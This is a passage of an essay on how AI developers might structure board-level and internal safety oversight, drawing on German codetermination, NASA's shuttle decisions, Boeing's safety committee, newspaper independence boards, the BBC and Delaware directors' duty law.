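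In 1976 Germany extended equal representation to companies in other industries with more than 2,000 employees, but left out the neutral member. FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a university law lecture, explains that the law requires a board of 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce. Shareholders and workers each get half the seats. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote.

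The rules for choosing the chair therefore determine which side wins a tie. In the first ballot, a candidate for chair needs two thirds of the board, or 14 of 20 votes, so neither side can elect anyone alone. If that ballot fails, the shareholders' members choose the chair and the workers' members choose the deputy, according to Arbeitshilfen für Aufsichtsräte's *Aufsichtsrat nach dem Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (2022), a guide for board members. The deputy doesn't get an extra vote. The shareholders' side can therefore choose the chair on its own by waiting for the second ballot.

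| | Coal and steel board of 11 (1951 law) | Board of 20 (1976 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' side | 5 votes | 10 votes |
| Workers' side | 5 votes | 10 votes |
| Who breaks a tie | The neutral member | The chair, with a second vote |
| Result when each side votes together | 6 to 5 for whichever side persuades the neutral member | 11 to 10 for the shareholders |

The shareholders' side wins only if it stays united. If one of its ten members votes with the workers' side, the workers' side wins 11 to 9 and the chair gets no second vote. But the workers' side may find it harder to stay united, because one of its seats belongs to the company's senior managers.

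Continental, a German maker of tyres and car parts, has a 20-member board of this kind. On 30 September 2020 the board approved cuts at three German sites, as Continental (2020) announced. Tyre production in Aachen was to stop by the end of 2021, affecting about 1,800 of the plant's 2,000 jobs, according to MarkLines' *Continental board approves reorganization plan*. It isn't clear from the announcement how the members voted or whether the chair, Wolfgang Reitzle, needed his second vote. A chair may seldom need it, because the workers' representatives know the chair will break a tie against them and have good reason to bargain for better redundancy terms instead.

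In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that German companies where workers had half the seats on the supervisory board traded at a 31 per cent discount to those where workers had a third. This suggests that investors expected workers to use their influence at shareholders' expense, even without the casting vote. However, the companies where workers had half the seats were also larger, and it is difficult to correct for every difference between large and small companies.

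A 1994 change in German law allowed a cleaner comparison. New stock corporations no longer had to give workers a third of the board seats, but existing ones still did. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. They found that companies with worker directors built up more capital, with no clear effect on profitability and no increase in the extra pay workers got from their employer. The worker directors could always be outvoted, so they probably influenced the companies through information and discussion. A safety expert in a minority on an AI company's board might do the same. But neither study measured accidents, and workers are better at protecting their own interests than those of strangers whom a product might harm.

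The neutral member is the most useful part of German law for an AI developer to copy. Suppose a safety council has three members from the product side and three from the safety side. If the chief executive picks the chair and the chair breaks ties, the product side will probably win most ties. A seventh member who needed two votes from each side to be nominated would have to be someone both sides considered fair.

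### A vote for AI workers

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Ferreras (2025) proposed going further than Germany by giving workers at AI companies their own chamber alongside the board, which represents investors. The two chambers would jointly choose the top managers, and the workers' chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras chose this design partly because a chair chosen by shareholders has the deciding vote in Germany.

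Her main argument is that AI changes quickly and the people who build it learn about problems long before regulators do. A regulator therefore has to choose between acting too early, on poor information, and acting too late. She thinks whistleblower protection helps only a little, because confidentiality agreements and generous departure packages can keep people quiet. Workers with a vote could object before a decision instead of leaking documents after it.

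This is a good argument for giving safety researchers a direct route to the board, but a weaker one for giving the whole workforce a veto, because workers may know about a danger and still want to launch. Most of OpenAI's staff signed the letter against the board in November 2023, many with money at stake, so a workers' chamber would almost certainly have sided with Sam Altman.

That dispute wasn't about a dangerous model, and staff might vote more cautiously if it were. They might also choose differently in a secret ballot than on a letter their colleagues could see. Tying votes to shares pledged to charity, as Anthropic reportedly does, would weaken the financial motive.

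A veto could also work against safety. If withholding a model counts as a strategic decision, a workers' chamber could block a delay as well as a launch. The rule would have to let either chamber stop a release but let neither force one. A smaller change would be to let the safety staff elect one member of the directors' safety committee by secret ballot. That member would bring the knowledge Ferreras wants the committee to have, and the other members could still outvote someone who was wrong.

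### The night before Challenger

NASA's engineers and contractors largely had the knowledge to prevent its two space shuttle disasters, but they couldn't make managers act on it. In the first, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. All seven people on board died.

Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, had to certify that they were ready to fly. The evening before the launch, with a freezing night ahead, its engineers told NASA by telephone that they were worried about the seals. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation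 but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol's approval was in effect required.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers did not poll the engineers before agreeing to recommend the launch, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed approval. The air temperature at launch the next morning was 36°F (2°C).

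The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster for President Reagan, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about the engineers' initial advice. Thiokol's approval right failed because the people exercising it wanted to please the organisation they were supposed to check. An outside firm that tests AI models could face the same pressure if it depends on the developer for its next contract.

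The engineers' evidence wasn't conclusive. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest flight, but also on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so managers could argue that temperature made no difference. The charts that night left out most of the flights without damage. When the Commission included them, the pattern was much clearer. All four flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. A good chair might have asked for the missing data, though nobody on the call seems to have thought of it.

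The burden of proof also shifted during the call. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. An AI safety committee can make the same mistake if it asks researchers to prove that a worrying test result means danger. When the evidence is ambiguous, which side has to prove its case may determine the outcome of the vote.

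### Technical authority after Columbia

After *Challenger*, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters. Seventeen years later, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle *Columbia* and hit its left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The chair of the mission management team cancelled one request after finding nobody who claimed a formal need for them. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, again killing seven people.

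The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, found that the headquarters safety office had little direct control over the shuttle programme's safety staff, who depended on the programme for funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Only this authority would be able to set technical standards, grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. This would have made it hard for managers to get around a rule by reinterpreting or waiving it.

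NASA carried this out in two stages. In 2005 its chief engineer began giving individual engineers formal authority over the standards for particular systems. Managers found this cumbersome, and over the next two years NASA replaced it with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, alongside the one for programme managers. NASA's centres and headquarters, not the programmes, funded the positions in these lines. An engineer who disagreed with a programme manager could appeal level by level up to NASA's administrator, who had the final say.

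In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* until some of the foam on its fuel tank had been redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait in the International Space Station for a rescue, so he was risking the vehicle more than the people. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections but accepted that the crew could get home safely. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned without serious damage.

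The process was much better than in 1986, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. He heard the objections directly from senior people whose budgets didn't depend on the launch, and he had to explain publicly why he was going ahead. An AI company could copy this fairly easily by requiring its chief executive to publish a written reason whenever they overrule the head of safety.

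Griffin had advantages that the head of an AI company lacks. He was under pressure to finish the space station before the shuttle retired, but he had no shares that would rise after a launch. His crew had volunteered for a dangerous job and could shelter in the space station as a fallback. If an AI model helps somebody start an epidemic, the victims haven't agreed to the risk and have no such fallback. The case for an independent authority that the head of the organization can't overrule is therefore stronger at an AI company than it was at NASA.

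NASA also had more time to learn about each vehicle, because it flew the same few shuttles for decades and engineers could apply what they learned from one flight to the next. An AI developer may replace a model before anybody fully understands it. That makes deciding what counts as an anomaly even more important, since a strange result that staff dismiss as a quirk may be the only warning they get.

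### Boeing's safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had developed the aircraft quickly to compete with a more fuel-efficient model from Airbus.

Before the two 737 MAX crashes, no committee of Boeing's board was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. Shareholders who later sued the directors alleged that the board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and had no system requiring managers to report safety problems to it. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, also chaired the board, and the directors got much of their information from him after the first crash.

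Boeing's board set up a temporary committee in April 2019 to review how the company designed and built its aircraft. On its advice, the directors created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August. Its chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and former submarine commander. He had spent much of his career around machines whose failures can kill their crews, which was excellent experience for the job. But he had also been a Boeing director since 2009, through the whole development of the MAX, so a newcomer would have found it easier to ask why the board had missed the problem.

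The suit was about the directors' duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss the main claim against them. At that stage she had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true, so she did not rule on whether the directors had broken the law. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the money to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for staff who raised concerns, add a director with safety expertise, keep the posts of chair and chief executive separate, and report publicly on safety each year.

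On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the hole were empty. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets, and that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the plane left the factory. Boeing's rules required a record of the panel's removal, but nobody made one, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

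The Aerospace Safety Committee had existed for more than four years by then. It may have prevented other accidents, and directors can't check every bolt. But the accident had causes beyond one worker's mistake. In February 2024 an expert panel reporting to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, described a disconnect over safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. A safety committee should find such problems, and this one had either missed them or failed to fix them.

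Boeing's committee had a broad duty to oversee safety, but it didn't approve each aircraft before delivery. The FAA certifies aircraft designs, and it kept the MAX on the ground in the United States for 20 months after the second crash. AI developers generally release models without such certification, so if a directors' committee at an AI company misses a fault, there may be no regulator to catch it. No one can withdraw a model after it has been stolen or published.

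The missing bolts suggest a check that such a committee could make without much technical knowledge. Each quarter, it could randomly choose ten changes to a model or its safeguards and ask someone outside the product team to trace each one from the original request to the final test. If three of the ten had no complete record, the directors would know they couldn't rely on managers' summaries, even if none of the three had caused harm.

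## What media boards show

Newspapers and broadcasters have set up bodies to protect editors from owners. An owner may want a newspaper to make more profit, support his politics or leave his other businesses alone, while readers expect the editor to print what the editor thinks is true. An AI developer has a similar problem when it tries to protect safety decisions from commercial pressure. Several owners have already tested the media rules.

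### The Times and its independent directors

In October 1980, the publisher Thomson announced that it would close *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* unless it found a buyer by the following March, according to *Purchase of The Times and The Sunday Times*, from the Leveson Inquiry into the British press. Rupert Murdoch, who already owned two large tabloids, bought them. The UK government's *Invitation to Comment* says the trade secretary approved the sale without the usual monopolies investigation because of the papers' finances, but attached conditions.

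Times Newspapers Holdings' *The Future of Times Newspapers* (1981) lists what Murdoch promised. The company's board would include outsiders called independent national directors, and a majority of them would have to agree before the company could appoint or remove either editor or sell either paper. They would also arbitrate disputes. Murdoch promised that neither he nor his managers would instruct the editors on news or opinion, but the board would set the editors' budgets.

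Sir Denis Hamilton, the company's chairman, led the committee that questioned Murdoch and approved these promises. Harold Evans, who edited *The Sunday Times* and sat on the committee, testified at the Leveson Inquiry (*Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012*) that Murdoch had offered Hamilton the chairmanship under the new ownership. Hamilton got the job and, by Evans's account, lost it within months. Evans considered Hamilton a man of complete integrity, but someone negotiating safeguards with a buyer shouldn't have a job offer from that buyer.

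Murdoch moved Evans to *The Times*, and about a year later, in March 1982, pressed him to resign. Murdoch said Evans had lost the confidence of senior journalists, while Evans's supporters blamed a disagreement over the paper's politics, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Editor leaves 'The Times'*. Evans held out for nearly a week before resigning, and newspapers reported during that time that he wanted the equivalent of NZ$1.33 million to leave. Ascherson's *Cross Words* quotes a history of the paper that mentions the independent directors only at the end, when the company asked them to approve Evans's successor.

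In *Owners and Editors*, Astor (1982) asked why Evans had not appealed to these directors. One likely reason is that winning would have done him little good, since his deputy and his managing editor had both tried to resign and the owner wanted him gone. Thirty years later, Murdoch told the Leveson Inquiry that he had sacked Evans, as Ponsford (2012) paraphrased it in *Sir Harold Evans*. Under the 1981 rule, Murdoch needed the directors' consent to sack him, but because Evans resigned, the company didn't have to ask for it.

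The directors knew about this weakness. In *Witness Statement*, Bagnall, Eccles and colleagues told the inquiry in 2011 that an owner could remove an editor "by means other than dismissal". They also thought it implausible that an owner with strong views would nominate an editor with very different ones. No editor had ever used the right of appeal, but the directors compared themselves to a nuclear weapon, which deters without being used. They pointed out that both papers had reported freely on phone hacking at the *News of the World*, another Murdoch title. This is some evidence that the arrangement worked, although by then rival papers had made the scandal impossible to ignore.

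James Harding, a later editor of *The Times*, left in a similar way in December 2012. Press Gazette reported that he offered his resignation after learning that Murdoch wanted a new editor. The company wanted to move John Witherow from *The Sunday Times* to *The Times* and was considering merging the two papers' editorial operations. This time the directors resisted, and in January 2013 they refused to confirm Witherow or his replacement at *The Sunday Times*. The Daily Beast (2013) called this a rare show of defiance.

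The company made both men acting editors. According to the statement that Press Gazette published, Witherow's appointment took effect immediately, "subject to formal approval". The directors confirmed both editors later that year, and InPublishing quoted the chief executive as saying that the company remained fully committed to the 1981 promises. The directors may have won that assurance by holding out, but Witherow ran the paper throughout. An approval right is weak if the company can go ahead temporarily while it waits for an answer. An AI developer could do the same by releasing a "preview" of a model that its safety committee hasn't yet approved.

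The government accepted a revised set of promises from the owner in 2019, and in February 2021 the owner applied for a full release from them, according to UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022). The independent directors didn't object. Likierman, writing for them, told the government that the promises were "no longer relevant" because technology had transformed the newspaper business, and that clauses in the editors' contracts would protect them better. Both editors also wrote in support. After the release, the law no longer required the six directors, and the owner proposed a committee of at least three members to monitor and mediate disputes.

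The directors were right that the newspaper business was far weaker in 2021 than in 1981. But an editor can give up a contractual right in return for money, and the directors existed partly to guard against that. The episode also shows that a promise to a government lasts only as long as the government wants it kept. OpenAI likewise needs California's consent to end their agreement about its safety committee, and a future attorney general might give it.

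### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in December 2007. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Bancroft family, which had controlled Dow Jones for about a century, made a special committee on editorial integrity a condition of the sale. *Meet the Editorial Committee* (Article & Journal Resources, 2007) reported that the committee had "rights of approval" over hiring and removing three senior editors, and could go to court to enforce its decisions. It had five members, including a former head of the Associated Press and a retired newspaper executive. *Dow Jones panel concerned about hacking scandal* (Fox Business) reported that each member received $100,000 a year.

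On paper, this body was stronger than the directors of *The Times* because the agreement expressly let it sue. It faced its first test within five months. According to Talking Biz News, in April 2008 the publisher, Robert Thomson, and the new chief executive of Dow Jones told the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, that they would prefer to choose their own editor. Brauchli, who had been in the post for less than a year, resigned, reportedly with a generous payment, and became an adviser to News Corporation.

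The committee learned of this only afterwards. The company's announcement mentioned a meeting with the committee, which could easily have led readers to think its members had agreed in advance. The members complained that being told so late failed to meet "the letter and the spirit" of the agreement, according to their published chronology, quoted by Talking Biz News. But they decided they had no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli (Poynter, 2011). They promised to take a more active part in the search for his successor (Newswatch, 2008), and then approved Thomson, who had helped push him out.

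The agreement didn't cover an editor who resigned voluntarily in return for money. Even so, the committee could probably have done more. According to Talking Biz News' *WSJ editorial oversight committee failed in first test* (2008), the journalist Dean Starkman argued that the committee's duty was to the newspaper and its readers, not to Brauchli, so his consent shouldn't have settled the matter. The committee could have asked a court whether the resignation was really voluntary, or refused to approve any successor until it had interviewed Brauchli in private and seen his departure terms. A lawsuit might have failed, and a long vacancy would have hurt the paper. Refusing Thomson would have been easier, and would have shown the owner that pushing out an editor didn't guarantee control over the choice of successor.

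A right to consent to an editor's dismissal protects readers only as long as the editor wants to stay. The owner can pay him to leave, or make the job so unpleasant that he accepts a smaller payment. Either way, the editor gives up his protection, and the readers, who lose from the deal, have no say in it. The same could happen at an AI developer whose board must approve the dismissal of its head of safety. If she resigns in return for a large payment and signs a confidentiality agreement, the board has no dismissal to approve and may never learn which model she was worried about.

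A company can't force its head of safety to stay, but it can write the rule to cover every kind of departure. The company might have to notify the safety committee before discussing exit terms with her, and no payment would be valid until the committee had spoken to her alone. She would remain free to tell the committee about safety problems after she left. The committee would also choose the acting replacement, so managers couldn't install their own candidate and delay a permanent appointment. The company could still get rid of her, but it would be harder to hide the reason or benefit from the vacancy.

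### A blocking share and full ownership

Reuters protects its independence with a single share. In 1941, the news agency adopted Trust Principles on integrity and freedom from bias. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special founders share to a new company run by trustees. According to Thomson Reuters, that share carries extra votes when somebody tries to acquire a large stake. Otherwise the trustees leave the business to its managers.

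The trustees faced their biggest test in 2007, when the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The rules barred anyone from holding 15 per cent or more of Reuters, but the Thomson family's holding company would own about 53 per cent of the combined business. The trustees could have blocked the deal but supported it, and the merged company adopted the Trust Principles. Two years later the trustees also backed the end of the company's London share listing. The company said this would not weaken its commitment to the principles, according to The Baron (2009), a website for former Reuters staff.

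The trustees may have been right to give way. Reuters was smaller than its main competitor, and a weaker agency might have had less money for reporting. But a rule against concentrated ownership did not prevent it once the trustees accepted the argument that the company needed to be bigger. The trustees of an AI company would hear a similar argument, that the company needs more computing power to keep up with rivals.

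Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then chairman of the Thomson Reuters trustees, said in 2014 that they were not a committee that received complaints and tried to judge them, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014). They promoted the principles through discussion inside the company. Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* sets the number of trustees at 14 to 18 and requires them to meet at least twice a year. This is enough to monitor who buys shares, which happens rarely and usually in public, but it would be far too little to monitor individual news reports or AI models.

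The Scott Trust owns all of *The Guardian*'s parent company and appoints the paper's editor. John Scott, whose family owned the paper, put it into the trust in 1936 to secure its independence. The trust is now legally a company. No outside shareholder can demand higher dividends, and nobody can buy the paper unless the trust agrees to sell.

In December 2024 the trust approved the sale of *The Observer*, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791, to Tortoise Media, a much smaller news company. Journalists at both papers had gone on strike against the sale because they feared for their jobs and *The Observer*'s future. Tortoise promised new investment, and the trust kept a minority stake in the buyer. Staff could embarrass the trustees but had no shareholders or higher board to appeal to. As sole owner, the trust faced no pressure from profit-seeking investors, but the trustees still had to decide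 which loss-making work to pay for.

A blocking share costs little and leaves managers alone most of the time, but its holders can only refuse what somebody else proposes. Full owners can replace the managers, change the budget or sell part of the business, but they can also make the same mistakes as any other owner. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is somewhere between the two, since it chooses most of the directors but owns almost none of the company. For an AI developer, a blocking share would be useful against a hostile takeover or a sale of the safety team's computing power. It wouldn't help with a dangerous launch unless its terms covered launches.

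### The BBC's chair as defender and judge

According to Eastern Eye, the chair of the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, is supposed to protect its independence and act in the public interest. These duties conflict when a powerful critic attacks the BBC for a mistake it may have made.

In May 2003 a BBC radio reporter, Andrew Gilligan, said the government had probably known that a claim in its dossier on Iraq's weapons was wrong. The government furiously denied it. On 6 July the BBC's governors, led by their chair, Gavyn Davies, publicly backed the management. Later that month Gilligan's source, the government scientist David Kelly, was found dead. Lord Hutton, a senior judge, then led an inquiry. His report in January 2004 called Gilligan's main allegation unfounded and criticised the governors for not investigating properly before defending it. Davies resigned the same day, and the director-general,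 Greg Dyke, left the next day after losing the governors' support.

Many people thought Hutton had been too kind to the government. Davies also had a good reason to resist, because a chair who gives in whenever ministers complain can't protect the BBC's independence. But he had publicly supported Gilligan's report before anyone had checked it thoroughly. After that, the governors would have been implicated in any finding against Gilligan.

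Parliament and the government have since changed the structure twice.

| Period | Body the chair leads | Last word on complaints about accuracy and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2006 | Board of Governors, all outsiders | The governors |
| 2007 to April 2017 | BBC Trust, all outsiders, above a separate executive board | The Trust |
| Since April 2017 | One board of outsiders and executives | Ofcom, the media regulator |

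The 2007 reform moved the chair further from the managers but left the Trust both overseeing the BBC and judging complaints about it. In November 2012 the director-general, George Entwistle, resigned after the programme *Newsnight* broadcast false accusations of child abuse, ending the shortest term of any director-general in the BBC's history, according to Poynter's *BBC Director General George Entwistle resigns after broadcasting false child abuse accusations* (2012). Separating the chair from the managers hadn't prevented the error. The 2017 reform went further by giving Ofcom, rather than the BBC, the final judgement on the BBC's conduct.

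Within the BBC, however, the conflict remained. The director-general is both chief executive and editor-in-chief, and since 2017 has sat on the same board as the chair. In October 2024 the programme *Panorama* joined parts of a speech that Donald Trump had delivered almost an hour apart. The edit made him appear to explicitly urge supporters to march on the US Capitol and "fight like hell", according to Castanet's *Furor over editing of Trump speech sparks 'existential crisis' at the BBC*. A board committee that included the chair, Samir Shah, and the director-general, Tim Davie, discussed the edit in January and May 2025 but did not correct it publicly.

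That November *The Daily Telegraph* published a memo by Michael Prescott, a former outside adviser on editorial standards, which criticised the edit among other things. Davie and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November. Shah apologised the next day for an "error of judgement", according to TRT World's *BBC apologises over Trump speech controversy as two executives resign*. Castanet's *BBC leaders grilled by lawmakers over its standards* reported that he later told members of Parliament the BBC should have established what had happened before the matter became public.

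Accounts of the board's role in Davie's resignation differ. He said the decision was entirely his own and thanked the chair and board for their "unswerving and unanimous support" (TRT World, *BBC's top executives resign after Trump speech fiasco*). But Barnett (2026), in *Matt Brittin*, linked the resignation partly to board disagreements over how to handle the affair. One director, Shumeet Banerji, also resigned, citing "governance issues".

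Shah stayed on as chairman and oversaw the search for a new director-general. In March 2026 the board appointed Matt Brittin, a former Google executive, and in July both men appeared before committees of both Houses of Parliament. Shah was still speaking as chairman on 2 December 2026, when the board named an outside panel to review the BBC's coverage of Gaza, according to TheWrap's *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage*. Press Gazette's *Ex-Panorama editor Rachel Jupp named next BBC News boss* reported in October that Trump's defamation case is due for trial in February.

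Staff were less forgiving of the leadership as a whole. In a survey leaked in April 2026, only 34 per cent said they trusted the BBC's senior leaders, down from 46 per cent a year earlier, according to Tiền Phong's *BBC lâm vào khủng hoảng chưa từng có vì ông Trump*. The figure had been almost as low in 2023, when the previous chair, Richard Sharp, resigned over his ties to the former prime minister Boris Johnson. The government effectively picks the BBC's chair, so a chair who defends the BBC against ministers may owe those ministers the job.

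Davies defended the BBC before he knew enough, while Shah and his colleagues knew about a fault for months without correcting it. Both problems are likely at an AI developer if the chair of its safety committee also speaks for the company. A chair who has told journalists that a model is safe will find it awkward to halt the model a week later. It would be better for managers to defend their own launches and for the chair to speak publicly only about what the committee examined and decided.

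### A dismissed editor and a released model

Media bodies mostly protect someone who wants to publish, whereas an AI safety committee may have to stop a release. An editor who loses his job to an interfering owner knows what happened and can complain, hire a lawyer or write a book about it, as Evans did. The people a dangerous model might hurt are usually strangers to the company and can't appeal to its directors before the launch, because they don't know they are at risk.

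The harm to a newspaper is also usually slow. An owner who installs an obedient editor may need months to change what the paper prints, and readers can notice and switch to another paper. The directors of *The Times* could therefore meet each editor every six months and still hope to deter interference. An AI model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers could do serious damage on its first day, before the next quarterly meeting.

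Journalism can sometimes cause harm quickly. *Newsnight*'s accusations spread within hours, and viewers wrongly identified a retired politician as the abuser. The BBC could still apologise, pay him damages and tell the public that he was innocent, though people had already believed the accusation for days. Shah apologised for the *Panorama* edit more than a year after it was broadcast, and the correction was still worth making. An apology would repair very little of the harm from an epidemic that somebody started with an AI model's help.

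An AI developer could still use the media rules for slower decisions, such as who runs the safety team and how much computing power the team gets. If managers replace a stubborn head of safety with an agreeable one, a committee with a formal say in appointments has time to object before the new head approves anything.

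## How a chair is held to account

Whether anyone can hold a chair to account depends on who can demand reasons, who can remove the chair, who can sue or fine, and what the public can see. The BBC's director-general resigned over a programme that anybody could watch, but if the chair of an AI developer's safety body makes a poor decision, outsiders may never learn that there was a decision.

| | Chief executive | Head of an internal council | Independent committee chair | Trustee |
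|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand reasons | The board | The chief executive, and the board if it asks | Fellow directors and, at OpenAI, two attorneys general | Fellow trustees |
| Who can remove the person | The board, unless a founder controls it | The chief executive | The board that made the appointment | Fellow trustees, when a term ends |
| Who can sue or fine | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Shareholders, if the head is a company officer | Shareholders or, for a nonprofit's director, an attorney general | At Anthropic, under the 2023 terms, the company and some large stockholders |
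| What the public sees | Launches, and whatever reasons he gives | Sometimes a name | A name and some written powers | Names, and the directors they elect |

The head of an internal council is the easiest of the four to remove, but the person who can remove them often wants the launch. This accountability makes a chair less likely to object. It would be better if the people who can question and dismiss a safety chair gained nothing from the launches she might stop. OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to this, although Sam Altman is one of the Foundation directors who could vote to replace Zico Kolter.

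A chair whom nobody can remove is also a problem. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special voting share is gone. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove such directors only for cause. This would protect a director who annoyed investors by delaying a model, but also one who never read the risk reports.

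### The duty of oversight

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee their company. This duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware judgment about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it.

To win a Caremark claim, a shareholder must show either that the directors never made a good-faith attempt to set up a system for hearing about serious problems, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Carelessness isn't enough. According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), the shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored red flags.

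Most of these claims fail before trial. The shareholder has to describe in detail the evidence of what directors knew before getting full access to it, because that evidence is inside the company. The claim also belongs to the company, so the shareholder must first persuade a judge that the board can't decide fairly whether to sue. That is difficult when most directors are independent. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people the company harmed.

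*Marchand v. Barnhill* is one of the exceptions. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, which made many customers ill, killed three and led the company to recall all its products. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's claim against the directors, but Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019 (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*).

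The shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's food-safety controls had failed more and more seriously before the outbreak, and Mondaq noted that there was no record of the board ever discussing these failings. Managers reported to the directors on general operations but, according to JD Supra, chose whether to mention food safety. The court thought this was inadequate for a subject so essential to the business. Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had complied with food regulations, but the court replied that this didn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The directors settled the following year for $60 million.

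The court also decided that one director, a former Blue Bell executive, was too close to the chief executive to judge fairly whether to sue him. The chief executive's family had supported the director's career and helped get a college building named after him. A safety chair who owns no shares in a developer could have the same problem if the chair's research laboratory depends on the developer's donations.

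An AI company's board could easily repeat Blue Bell's mistake by letting managers choose which test results to pass on. A rule on which incidents managers must report would help the directors legally and practically.

But directors' legal duty is only to try. A board that reads a safety report every month, argues about the latest one for an hour, and then approves a launch that kills people has probably met that duty. Courts can punish directors for not finding out, but hardly ever for deciding badly. Jones Day also thought *Marchand* was no "sea change" in the law. The suit against Boeing's directors followed, but plaintiffs still lose most of these cases.

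It is also unclear how far the duty covers a launch that breaks no law. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because failing to foresee a business risk is different from failing to monitor illegal conduct. Releasing a dangerous model may be legal. However, California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a launch that violates its developer's framework may be illegal, which would make an oversight claim easier.

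A Delaware judge ruled in a 2023 case about McDonald's that a company's officers also owe this duty, and must watch for serious problems within their own areas and report them upwards. The head of a safety council who suppressed a warning could therefore be liable if they count as an officer.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance profit against the public benefit, and in Delaware they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough.

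This threshold affects OpenAI and Anthropic very differently. Anthropic is listed, so any medium-sized pension fund could meet the $2 million requirement, even though two per cent of the company would be about $30 billion at its expected value of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI isn't listed, so only the Foundation and a few very large investors are likely to qualify. The threshold applies to suits about the balance itself, so a smaller shareholder should still be able to bring an ordinary Caremark claim.

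Few such suits are likely to succeed. The law treats directors as having met their balancing duty if their decision was informed, they had no personal interest in it, and a person of ordinary sound judgement could have approved it. Directors also owe no duty to the public merely because the company has a public purpose. A family harmed by a model might sue the company under ordinary injury law, but it couldn't sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. A shareholder is at least as likely to complain that the directors were too cautious as that they weren't cautious enough.

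OpenAI's Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders. Its directors answer in court mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both are elected, which gives them some reason to act if the public is angry. But they also deal with crime, pollution and fraud, and may not notice a weak safety committee until something has gone wrong.

### What the AI rules require

None of the main rules on frontier AI makes a named person pay for a bad safety decision.

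| Rule | What it requires on responsibility | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that describes internal governance | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The company, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Safety audits | The company |
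| EU code of practice | Managers and directors with assigned safety roles | The company, under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, because the accord is voluntary |

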